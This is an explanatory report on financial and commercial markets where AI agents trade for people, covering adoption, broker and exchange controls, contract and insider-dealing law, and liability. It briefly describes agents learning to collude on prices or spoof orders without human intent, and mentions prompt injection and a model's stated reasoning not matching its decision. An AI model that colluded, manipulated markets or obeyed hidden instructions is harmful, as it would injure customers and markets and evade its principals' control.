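# Markets in which most participants are AI agents: keeping them aligned with human intentions, regulating them and detecting what emerges

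## What a market of AI agents is, and how far such markets exist

In a market of AI agents, software systems acting for people and firms do most of the searching, pricing, negotiating and trading. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Most of these agents now run on a large language model, the kind of text-generating model behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent might buy shares for a saver, set an online shop's prices or negotiate a delivery date with a supplier.

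Conventional programs have done much of the trading in shares and currencies for well over a decade. Agents that run on language models came later and still have only a small presence in finance. Their spread to ordinary customers in 2026 has intensified a dispute over how to govern markets that they might come to dominate. Some people think the existing rules for firms and brokers are enough. Others want to give agents their own identities and liability rules, redesign markets around them, or have a person approve what each agent does.

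### Who acts for whom

The principal is the person or firm for whom an agent acts. The deployer puts the agent to work in a market, and the developer builds the model or the agent software. One firm can fill several of these roles. Since May 2026, customers of Robinhood, a US retail brokerage, have been able to connect agents of their choice to its trading system, according to *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* in The Paypers. Such a customer is both principal and deployer, and the developer is a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. In September, Robinhood announced agents that run inside its own app. For these agents, the brokerage does much of what a deployer does, though the customer still provides the money and the instructions.

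The principal gives the agent a mandate, which is a recorded authority that sets out what the agent may do, up to what amount and for how long. Mandates can be narrow or wide. In a hypothetical example from a legal commentary on Mondaq, an executive holds £250,000 of her employer's shares in a £1 million portfolio and instructs a program to keep the holding below a quarter of the total. If she moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio, the shares rise to about 31% of what remains, and the program sells without exercising any judgement. If she instead asks an agent to manage her exposure to the employer prudently, taking account of her tax position, her need for cash and her other investments, the agent decides whether to sell, when and how much. She then exerts her influence earlier, through the wording of the mandate, the data that reach the agent and the limits on its actions.

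### Three kinds of automated participant

The oldest trading programs follow fixed rules. The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders electronically in the early 1970s, and by the 1980s firms ran programs that traded shares against index futures (contracts on the level of a share index) when the two prices diverged. High-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders faster than a person can read a price, grew out of the same approach. A programmer writes the conditions for a trade, so someone with access to the code can, in principle, work out what the program will do with a given input.

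Other programs learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The programmer specifies a reward, such as profit. The program tries different actions, records the reward from each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. Nobody writes the resulting strategy, and the surest way to find out how the program will behave is to run it.

Agents that run on language models take instructions in ordinary words, and these can be very general. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has to plan how to do this, which includes dealing with other businesses. In finance, older machine-learning models typically forecast a price or a return. *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026),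 explains that newer agents often gather news, prices and charts, store past experience, reason about a decision, place the order and use the outcome in later decisions.

No one can read the aims of such an agent off its code. Developers first train the underlying model to predict the next word of a text, then train it further on human ratings or written principles, and often add instructions that the user never sees. Hadfield and Koh liken the result to an incomplete contract, because a reward specification can't cover every case an AI system will meet, just as an employment contract can't cover every case that may arise between employer and employee. The agent optimises something, but its makers can't be sure what, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem.

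Real systems mix the types. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded before, describes a program in which a language model reads the news and estimates how likely an event is. The program then sets the stake using the Kelly criterion, a fixed betting formula. An AI coding tool wrote most of the program.

### Four forms of market

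Stock and futures exchanges typically keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and match those offers. Market makers keep both buy and sell offers in the book and earn the difference between the two prices. Other traders depend on market makers to keep those offers in place. In the US "flash crash" of 2010, fast trading firms pulled back their offers while share prices plunged.

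In shops, on most websites and at filling stations, the seller posts a price and the buyer either pays it or doesn't buy. Algorithms already set many posted prices on digital platforms, and German petrol stations began using them in 2017, as Hadfield and Koh note. AI agents can automate the buyer's side too, by checking every shop's price before each purchase, which few people have the patience to do.

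Much trade between businesses goes through bilateral negotiation, where two parties bargain in private. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a person can gain by sending a delegate who is less eager to reach a deal. The choice of human delegates is limited to the people available, but a principal can set a software agent's stubbornness more or less at will. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 and a seller would accept $80, so a deal would create a gain of $20 to share. If both principals tell their agents to hold out for $15 of it, there is no deal and the $20 is lost.

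The least developed form is a market in which agents buy services from other agents. For example, a portfolio agent might pay one agent to analyse a satellite image and another to check a contract. Robinhood now offers something close to this. Its customers' agents can use data and analysis tools from eleven companies, most priced between $5 and $30 a month (Robinhood, 2026), but the customer still buys the subscription.

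### Prices, price impact and costs to outsiders

A small example illustrates most of the economic terms used in disputes about agents. Two online shops sell similar charging cables, which cost them $2 each. Each shop sells 14 cables a day, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. If both charge $6, each sells eight cables and makes a profit of $32 a day. A shop that changes its price to $5 or $7 while the other stays at $6 makes only $30. Economists call $6 the competitive price, or Nash price, meaning the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone.

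If both charge $8, each sells six cables and earns $36. This is the monopoly price, the common price at which the two shops earn the most together. It is hard to maintain because a shop that drops to $7 on its own earns $40, while its rival's earnings fall to $30. Collusion means that prices stay above the competitive level because rivals would punish a seller that undercuts them, for example with a price war. Collusion is tacit when the sellers have made no agreement.

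Price impact is easiest to see in an order book. Suppose the book holds 100 shares for sale at $10.00, another 100 at $10.05 and another 100 at $10.10. A buyer who wants 300 shares at once takes all of them, pays an average of $10.05 per share and leaves the last price at $10.10. Three hundred agents that each buy one share in the same second have the same effect. Agents' behaviour is correlated when they act alike at the same time because they share models, data or instructions, without coordinating.

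An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the deal. Suppose the 300 agents in the example sell instead, and the price drops. A lender sees the lower price and demands repayment from someone who borrowed against the same shares but took no part in the trades. Neither the sellers nor their agents have a reason to consider this harm unless a rule or an instruction makes them.

### The economic case for agents

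Buying something takes effort as well as money. The buyer has to find sellers, compare offers, sometimes haggle, and check that the other side delivers. People often avoid this work by taking the first acceptable offer or by not buying at all. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce these transaction costs dramatically. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who explained the existence of firms by the cost of using markets. They expect people to use an agent when the effort it saves outweighs any loss in the quality of the decision, so a somewhat careless agent can still be worth having. On the supply side, much depends on whether an agent works inside one platform or across several. They also expect new kinds of market to become practical, since agents make it easier to find out what people want, verify identities and enforce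 contracts.

But easier search can also congest a market. An agent can ask a hundred plumbers for a quote as easily as one, leaving a hundred plumbers with a request to answer for a single job. Shahidi and colleagues count congestion among the new frictions, along with price obfuscation, where sellers make their true prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

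Agents bring real markets closer to the textbook one, in which buyers and sellers face no friction and prices combine information about what everyone wants. But Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent knows its principal's preferences only imperfectly, which easier search doesn't fix. The principal may simply get the wrong goods, as if she had made a mistake herself. If many agents err, prices can also stop reflecting what people want. This pricing problem disappears when each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. It returns if agents systematically favour one marketplace, or if somebody learns to manipulate them.

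The models that Hadfield and Koh review differ on whether AI agents benefit the people they act for. In one, by Annie Liang, AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of other people's stand-ins for a good match. When enough traits matter, small errors in how the stand-ins represent people make the result worse than meeting just two people in person. In another, by Dai and Koh, the agents' skewed choices push sellers' prices down, and consumers can be better off overall despite the agents' mistakes. These are theoretical results about stylised markets. Lower search costs seem to be the best-supported benefit of using agents. How much of that benefit reaches the principal depends on how errors are distributed across agents, and agents built on the same few models are unlikely to make independent errors.

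### What "most participants" can mean

Whether agents make up most of a market depends on whether one counts accounts, trading volume, orders or decisions. In 2008 some 300 securities firms and hedge funds specialised in high-frequency trading in US shares. They were a negligible fraction of the market's accounts, but such firms made up an estimated 60 to 73% of trading volume in 2009 and about half in 2012. Their share of orders would have been higher still, because they cancel most of the orders they place. Counting decisions would give a different result again, because a pension fund that chooses to sell a million shares and lets an algorithm split the sale into thousands of small orders has made one human decision.

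In some markets, programs long ago came to account for more than half of trading volume, though they mostly follow fixed rules or narrow statistical models. CNA puts the algorithmic share of spot currency trading, meaning exchange at today's price, at 70 to 80%, and other estimates are above 90%. None of these figures measures language-model agents.

The best figures for those come from Robinhood itself. It opened its system to outside agents in May 2026, at first only for trading shares, and says that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by 29 September. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) puts the brokerage's customer base at roughly 29 million, so about one customer in two hundred had such an account. Opening an account does not mean that a customer has let an agent trade.

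In the same announcement, Robinhood wrote that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts's article describes this as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but a tool use can be a request for a share price or a look at the portfolio. The figure comes to some 200 uses a day for each account, so most are very probably lookups. Neither text gives the number of actual trades, which would be far more informative.

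The amount of money in agent accounts is a better guide to their use than clicks. On 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that assets in these accounts had passed $250 million, according to the Chinese version of the call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That translation contains errors elsewhere (it puts subscribers to the company's paid plan at five million in one place and over four million in another), so the figure deserves some caution. If it is right, agents had access to about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or around $1,700 an account. Tenev also pointed out that the accounts start empty, so customers chose to put every dollar there, and he said growth in use was accelerating.

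Even that money is not all under the agents' sole control. In the version that runs inside the app, customers must approve each trade unless they turn this requirement off. How many customers have access to that version is a little uncertain. Roberts wrote at the end of September that all customers would have access that week, but Robinhood's announcement promised it "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. A month later, Tenev described it as available. Other brokerages and crypto firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents.

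Reported shares are higher for Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The CNA commentary reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets, the accounts that hold users' funds. The evidence is weak. The commentary is an opinion piece, and its wallet figure comes from the analytics platform LayerHub, which drew on data from the news site CoinDesk. One person can open many wallets, and "bot" can mean a ten-line script as well as a language-model agent. Even if both figures are accurate, whether automated traders make up most of the market depends on whether one counts the most profitable accounts, where they are a majority, or all wallets, where they are a minority.

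Professional firms seem to use AI agents widely for office work but rarely for trading. A Cambridge survey found that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their trading, if any, goes through agents. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She relied on a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board and warned that the position could change quickly. Shopping looked similar, in that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations and a person still made the purchase. Agents can now make the purchase too, since Robinhood has offered a virtual card since May that has a spending limit and that an agent can use to pay.

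In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee found no adoption of agentic AI on a scale that would threaten the financial system. The CNA commentary objects that the committee looks at regulated firms and misses the thousands of individuals who build agents at home. The objection has some merit, since a survey of banks would not cover those individuals. The Robinhood figures suggest that they exist but, at that large brokerage at least, account for very little money. Much of what is known about language-model traders therefore comes from experiments. Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues collected up to September 2026, 80 tested a system that issued trades, whether on past prices, in a simulation or live, and only 47 of those 80 explicitly accounted for the cost of trading. Any profits in the other 33 may disappear on a real exchange, where trading costs money.

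### Three practical questions

Even small deployments raise two questions that a larger market would make pressing. The first is whose intentions the agent serves. The executive who asked for prudence gets the agent's interpretation of prudence, which depends on her wording, the developer's training and the data available to the agent. The second is who is responsible for the result. Roberts found it unclear who would be legally liable if an agent's trade went wrong, and Robinhood says following its agents is like taking a tip from the internet or a friend.

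Brokerages, model developers and exchanges each see only part of what agents do together. A brokerage sees the accounts on its own platform. A developer sees requests to its model, often without learning what trades followed, and an exchange sees orders without knowing which model, if any, produced them. If ten thousand agents at five brokerages sell the same share on the same morning because they run on the same model, each of these companies has only some of the information needed to explain the sales.

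## The view that existing rules suffice

Some regulators and lawyers hold that existing rules already make whoever puts an agent to work responsible for its trades. On this view, a brokerage owes the same duties whether it trades through a clerk, a formula or a language model, and a saver who lets a program spend her money is treated as having spent it herself. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral because they apply to what people do in a market, whatever tools they use.

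One argument for relying on existing rules is that a law regulating "AI agents" has to define them, which gives firms a reason to sell products that fall just outside the definition. A duty to keep erroneous orders off an exchange leaves no such gap. It applies to orders however they are generated, so it covers language models even though it predates them. Another argument is that the deployer is usually in the best position to prevent harm, because it chooses the agent, sets its limits and can switch it off. If the deployer has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to avoid any agent it can't control.

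Firms that blame their AI systems for mistakes have had little success so far. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is what a supporter of neutral rules would predict.

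### What its supporters have said

The most senior supporter of this view is Atkins, the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He rejected the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, and placed AI in a line of technologies that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape. He said that firms stay responsible for the results of the tools they deploy and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use.

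His main historical example involved more new rulemaking than this suggests. When electronic trading systems spread in the late 1990s, the SEC first let them operate under a series of no-action letters, in which its staff promise not to recommend enforcement. It then wrote new rules, Regulation ATS, that let such systems register as brokers instead of exchanges. The precedent supports starting with the old principles and writing new rules once a market has matured, but it doesn't show that the old rules were enough.

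Jarvis (2026) reported that in October the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said that guidance might come too late. (Brian Daly held the post in July, according to Debevoise's *Director Daly’s Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026).) The remark implies that existing duties already bind advisers who use AI, but it leaves advisers to work out what those duties require. The previous December, the division's director had asked whether an AI agent might itself need to register and who is liable when its output is wrong, according to Mondaq's *Risk #3*.

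The SEC's examiners also plan to check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties to clients and their supervision procedures, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). In *GenAI*, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes its rules as technologically neutral. They require a broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. For AI agents, FINRA suggests tracking what they do, limiting their actions and deciding where a person should check them.

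In Europe, Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial law at Bocconi University, said in 2025 that the EU's Market Abuse Regulation and its main trading law, MiFID II, remain relevant. His claim is about the legal categories and doesn't extend to current enforcement. He wanted supervisors to have better detection tools, and he proposed that developers build automatic circuit breakers into trading systems to stop them before they risk manipulating a market. UNN's *Manipulation in financial markets*, which relays his comments from Euronews, also quotes Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, who thinks regulation needs strengthening because agents can learn to collude without communicating.

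### What a broker must do when the agent sends the orders

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy 100 shares. The agent sends the order, misreads the confirmation as an error message and resends the order every second. After ten minutes it has ordered 60,000 shares.

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II, under the title *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details. The UK kept the Article 17 duties after Brexit, with those for banks and large investment firms in the PRA Rulebook.

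Article 5 of the standard in the FCA Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a firm to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, using a method the firm has set out in advance. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. This is harder to show for a language model than for a fixed program, because the same instruction can produce different actions on different days, and a developer may change the model while the broker's own code stays the same. A cautious broker would treat a new model version as a substantial update and run the tests again. Even then, good results on a thousand trial instructions are only limited evidence of how the model will act on the next one.

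Before an order reaches the exchange, it must pass automatic checks on its price, value and volume and on the number of messages sent. These checks are routine enough to have their own codes in the FIX Trading Community's messaging standard for trading software (*ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*). One, a price collar, blocks orders outside a set range. In the example, each order looks normal by itself, so it would pass the price and value checks. The message limit would catch it if the broker had set it low enough. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on.

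The firm must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The European Commission requires it to have a kill switch that can, as a last resort, immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, says a single decision should be enough to do this. The kill switch can't undo completed trades, so if the exchange has already filled 400 of the customer's orders, she owns 40,000 shares.

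How much of this applies to a customer's own agent depends on how the agent connects. Some customers have direct electronic access, which lets them send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's trading code. Article 17, as reproduced in the glossary entry *Direct Electronic Access (DEA)*, requires the broker to assess whether such a customer is suitable, cap her trading and credit, and monitor her orders. The broker must also have a written agreement that keeps it responsible under the directive. According to the summary in regalert.today's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA took the same position on direct access and outsourced systems in a 2026 briefing.

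Ordinary retail customers rarely have direct electronic access, because their broker controls exactly when an order enters the market. The same is probably true of an agent that sends orders through a retail broker's interface. Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series* explains that the definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only route orders. On a literal reading, a broker that only passes on the orders of a customer's agent may not be engaged in algorithmic trading, while the customer, who does use an algorithm, is not an investment firm. The broker would still have to report suspicious orders under the Market Abuse Regulation, but the most detailed European controls might not apply until the order reached another firm that executes orders by algorithm. A broker that supplies its own agent has a much weaker argument that it falls outside the rules.

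The US rule is simpler. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must block orders that exceed a preset credit limit, fall outside sensible price or size limits, or look like duplicates. It must also restrict access to people and accounts it has approved, and send immediate trade reports to its surveillance staff. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are themselves brokers. It therefore can't rely on a spending limit inside the customer's agent. The duplicate check is the natural remedy for the agent that buys 100 shares every second. When a retail broker passes its orders to a wholesale dealer, at least part of this duty falls on the dealer.

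The SEC's first case under the rule shows why such duties are attractive. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades within 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty. Nobody at Knight had meant to send those orders, but the SEC only had to show that the firm's controls were inadequate.

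For futures, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) places the main duties on the exchange. Its electronic trading principles of 2020 require a futures exchange to have rules against disruption from electronic trading, to run every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. A broker whose customer's agent trades futures has to follow the exchange's rules. If the broker also clears the trades, separate CFTC rules require it to set limits for each customer and screen orders against them. The 2020 principles replaced a more specific proposal, Regulation AT, which would have made some automated traders register and given the CFTC access to their source code. The industry fought it for years and the CFTC withdrew it. Supporters of neutral rules can point to that history, though the industry's opposition doesn't show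 that the proposal was bad.

These controls all protect the market and the broker's balance sheet, but they do much less for the customer. If her agent puts all her savings into one small company, at the market price and in modest orders, the orders pass every check. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, but this duty does not apply in a self-directed account, where they make no recommendations.

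### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. Its strictest duties apply to systems it lists as high-risk, which in finance are those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The list omits trading, so an agent that buys shares does not need the risk management, logging and human oversight that the Act requires of a credit-scoring system.

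Some of the Act's other rules reach trading agents indirectly. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That last duty does not apply when agents deal only with each other. No provision sets an order limit or requires an agent to reveal itself to an exchange. The case for existing rules in the EU therefore depends on financial law.

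### Contracts that no person has read

Outside exchanges, the basic worry is whether agents can make binding contracts. US law settled most of this about 25 years ago. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a company's purchasing agent orders 500 chairs from a supplier's sales agent, the company normally has to pay for them.

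The official comment to the 1999 act even considers learning machines. It assumes that an electronic agent stays within its preset programming, but adds that AI might one day let programs learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and it leaves the courts to adapt the definition. The act also lets an individual undo some mistakes made in dealing with a machine, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. That provision covers only people's own mistakes, so it doesn't help a buyer whose agent orders the wrong thing.

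In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, adopted a model law on automated contracting that does more to address unexpected behaviour. It has no legal force unless a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This exception might well apply to a supplier whose sales agent receives an order for 50,000 chairs from a firm with twenty employees.

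Existing rules apply less clearly to consumer payments. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but if she gave the card to an agent, its purchases will often look authorised, even if she wanted something else. She then depends on the shop's return policy or the card company's dispute process. Breeden named consent to multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones among the biggest open issues in shopping by AI agents, and the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

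### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on contracts between algorithms comes from Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, ran a program on a cryptocurrency exchange operated by a company called Quoine. B2C2's programmer had set the program to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each whenever the order book held too few offers to calculate a price. On 19 April 2017 a fault stopped Quoine's own market-making program, which left few offers in the book. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether on their behalf at whatever price was available, which led it to accept B2C2's fallback offers.

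B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received roughly 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued, among other things, that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In such cases it matters whether the other side knew of the mistake. A program has no knowledge, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal chose the programmer's. It considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and asked whether he had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and in order to exploit that mistake. The court found that he had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. One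 judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test works because a person typed in the price of 10 bitcoin. Suppose B2C2 had instead told a language-model agent to keep a sensible offer in the market, and the agent chose that price when the order book emptied. The developer trained a general model and may never have heard of the exchange, and the deployer only asked for a sensible offer. A court looking for a person who chose the price to exploit a mistake would find nobody, and the contract would stand. Traders could therefore reduce their liability by giving their agents vaguer instructions.

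The judgment doesn't force this outcome. The majority was reasoning about deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, and the trial judge had said that the law might need to develop for machines with something like a mind of their own. A court could look at what the deployer knew, including whether it left the agent running after seeing it make such offers before. It could also treat the agent's records as the principal's knowledge, much as the law often treats what a human agent knows. If the log contained "this buyer must have made an error", a judge would surely want to read it, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision. Mance's approach seems the easiest to apply to language models, because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything at the time of the trade.

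The problem is smaller on regulated exchanges. Many have rules for cancelling trades at clearly erroneous prices, which they can identify by comparison with a reference price. MiFID II requires regulated markets to be able to cancel or correct trades in exceptional cases. Businesses that negotiate privately have no exchange to do this, so they would have to write a similar clause into their contract.

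### An agent sells while its owner has inside information

Insider dealing is a harder test for neutral law, because the offence depends on the link between what a person knows and why a trade happens. Suppose an employee learns on Monday that her company's results, due the following week, will be bad. On Tuesday her agent, which has a broad instruction to manage her exposure to her employer prudently, sells £100,000 of the company's shares. The price falls by 20% when the results come out, so she has avoided a loss of £20,000.

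The UK's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits a person with inside information from using it to deal, directly or indirectly, so she can break the rule without placing the trade herself. In EU law, from which the UK rules derive, authorities may presume that an insider who traded used the information, unless she rebuts this.

Her best defence is that she gave the instruction months ago, has not changed it since and never let the agent see her work. But as Mondaq points out, an old instruction is not necessarily enough. The regulation protects trades that fulfil a genuine obligation that arose before the person had the information, and a mandate she could withdraw at any time may not create one. She might do better to argue that the agent made the decision, as an independent portfolio manager would. No court seems to have decided whether a program can be treated as such a manager.

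Small changes in the facts make her position clearly worse. If she moves cash out of the account because she knows this will make the agent sell, she has used the information without typing "sell". If her agent shares a memory or a login with the assistant that summarises board papers, the information may reach the trading decision without her noticing. Mondaq therefore recommends separating the two systems, and warns that buying separate products achieves little if they share data.

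If the employee instead learns that results will be excellent, she might pause the agent so that it doesn't sell. Using inside information to cancel an order already with a broker is an offence, but using it to stop an agent from creating a future order may not be. An employee who lets the agent run on bad news and pauses it on good news could profit in both cases, and it would be hard to prove why she did so.

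US law offers a clearer route, because Rule 10b5-1 gives insiders a defence if they set up a trading plan before they had the inside information and keep no influence over it afterwards. The plan may use a formula or a computer program, or leave the decision to another person who lacks the information. A language-model agent is a computer program, but the rule seems meant for programs that determine the amount, price and date of a trade in a way somebody could check beforehand. An agent that exercises judgement more closely resembles the other person, although it isn't a person.

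Existing law can resolve most of these variations if there are good records of who could change the mandate and what data the agent could read. The law is already stricter for senior managers, who generally may not trade in a set period before results are published, whatever they know. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined a former Wizz Air executive £123,500 for trading in such periods and failing to report trades. Such a rule works equally well on agents because nobody has to reconstruct how a decision was made.

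### When the broker says it deployed nothing

The principle that the deployer answers for the agent only helps if people can agree on who the deployer is. Robinhood classifies the agents that customers connect as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and it tells customers in its disclosures that they bear all the risk of the agents' trades. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* compares Robinhood with other brokers. Public requires the customer's approval before an agent goes live. Coinbase lets the customer set strict limits on trade size and spending, and SoFi's Composer follows rules that customers can test on past prices.

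Such terms worried seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, who wrote to Atkins in June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, sent the SEC 13 questions. They asked, among other things, whether it had approved these services, what limits it required, and whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent reduces the broker's duties. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Other questions were whether the SEC had studied herding by similar agents and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and, last, whether Congress needs to act. The members urged the SEC to return to its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive analytics.

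The lawmakers requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August and noted that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never. The October statements on advice and examinations come closest to a public answer, but they don't address most of the 13 questions. FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* reports that Senator Mark Warner asked Atkins in February whether banks and brokers had proper guardrails for agents. Atkins replied that people were still experimenting and that it was probably too early to tell.

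Supporters of existing law have a good reply to part of the objection. A broker can't contract out of its public duties, because the US Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the act or its rules. Robinhood's disclaimers therefore can't weaken Rule 15c3-5, whatever they say about third parties. But the disclaimers largely describe a limit that already existed, since self-directed customers have never had a right to have their broker check whether their trades are wise.

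The easy case, according to elmerdata.ai, is a broker that builds the agent. The view is harder to defend when the broker supplies the account, a developer supplies the model and the customer connects the two, because the customer is then probably the deployer. She answers for a system that she can't test and that its developer can change overnight. The incentive argument assumed that the deployer could prevent the harm, but here the developer and the broker could do far more to prevent it. Neutral law may still be workable if regulators decide that brokers who invite agents onto their platforms have deployed them in some sense, but that would be a new interpretation with large consequences, and the SEC hasn't adopted it.

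### Intent and the behaviour of many agents together

Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, sees a more basic difficulty. In *Agentic AI and securities law*, he argues that securities law depends on finding out who decided what, and why, but an agent can plan and act for long periods without human direction. His clearest example is manipulation, a doctrine that he says assumes an actor who intends to mislead the market. US law against spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts them, requires that intent. If an agent learns to place and cancel orders because this earns money, its deployer may never have wanted it to. Competition law faces a related problem when pricing agents keep prices high without any agreement.

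The reply is stronger in Europe than in the United States. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give or are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and supervisors can impose administrative penalties without proving an intention to mislead. It expressly includes certain effects of algorithmic trading. In the US, prosecutors and regulators can often rely on a firm's failure to supervise, as the SEC did with Knight, and recklessness is enough for some fraud charges. A deployer who saw its agent spoofing and left it running would risk penalties under either system. Hall would rather have Congress act promptly than leave courts to settle the rules through years of enforcement, the approach he says the US tried with crypto. Writing to the Treasury secretary in June, Warner (2026) warned that unclear rules on agents both hold back innovation and put customers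 at risk, a complaint many firms share.

Breeden's objection that the present frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" is weak if it only means that they predate the technology, since contract law predates the telephone and still covers agreements made by phone. But she also has a more specific concern, which is whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do together, even if each firm uses its models well. A thousand brokers might each test their systems, limit their customers' orders and keep a working kill switch, while their customers' agents all sell the same share for the same reason. No broker would have broken a rule, and although exchanges can pause trading in such a case, the duties described here do not require anybody to prevent it.

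The records might not explain it afterwards either. When an investment firm's own algorithm makes the investment decision, the EU transaction report includes a code for that algorithm. When a customer decides through her own agent, the report identifies the customer but contains nothing about the model.

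## The view that agents need identities and liability rules of their own

Supporters of new rules point first to gaps in the records, such as transaction reports that identify a customer but not the model behind her agent. They argue that existing law, which depends on finding a person to sue, fine or question, will fail when nobody can tell whom an agent acts for and will achieve little when the responsible person can't pay.

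Suppose an agent orders $80,000 worth of coffee from an importer on credit, has it delivered to a rented warehouse and never pays. The law attributes the order to whoever used the agent, so the importer has a strong claim but can't identify whom to sue. If it traces the order to a company with $500 in the bank, the claim is nearly worthless. Human fraudsters do this too, but they have to spend time on each victim, while one person with agents could approach a thousand importers in an afternoon.

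Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give agents an incentive to behave well. Some answers could come from company law, which requires a company to register, keep accounts and give an address where people can serve legal papers. An agent could likewise have an entry in a register, a record of its transactions and a named person who accepts claims against it. More radically, the law could give the agent a legal status of its own, so that it could own assets and creditors could sue it.

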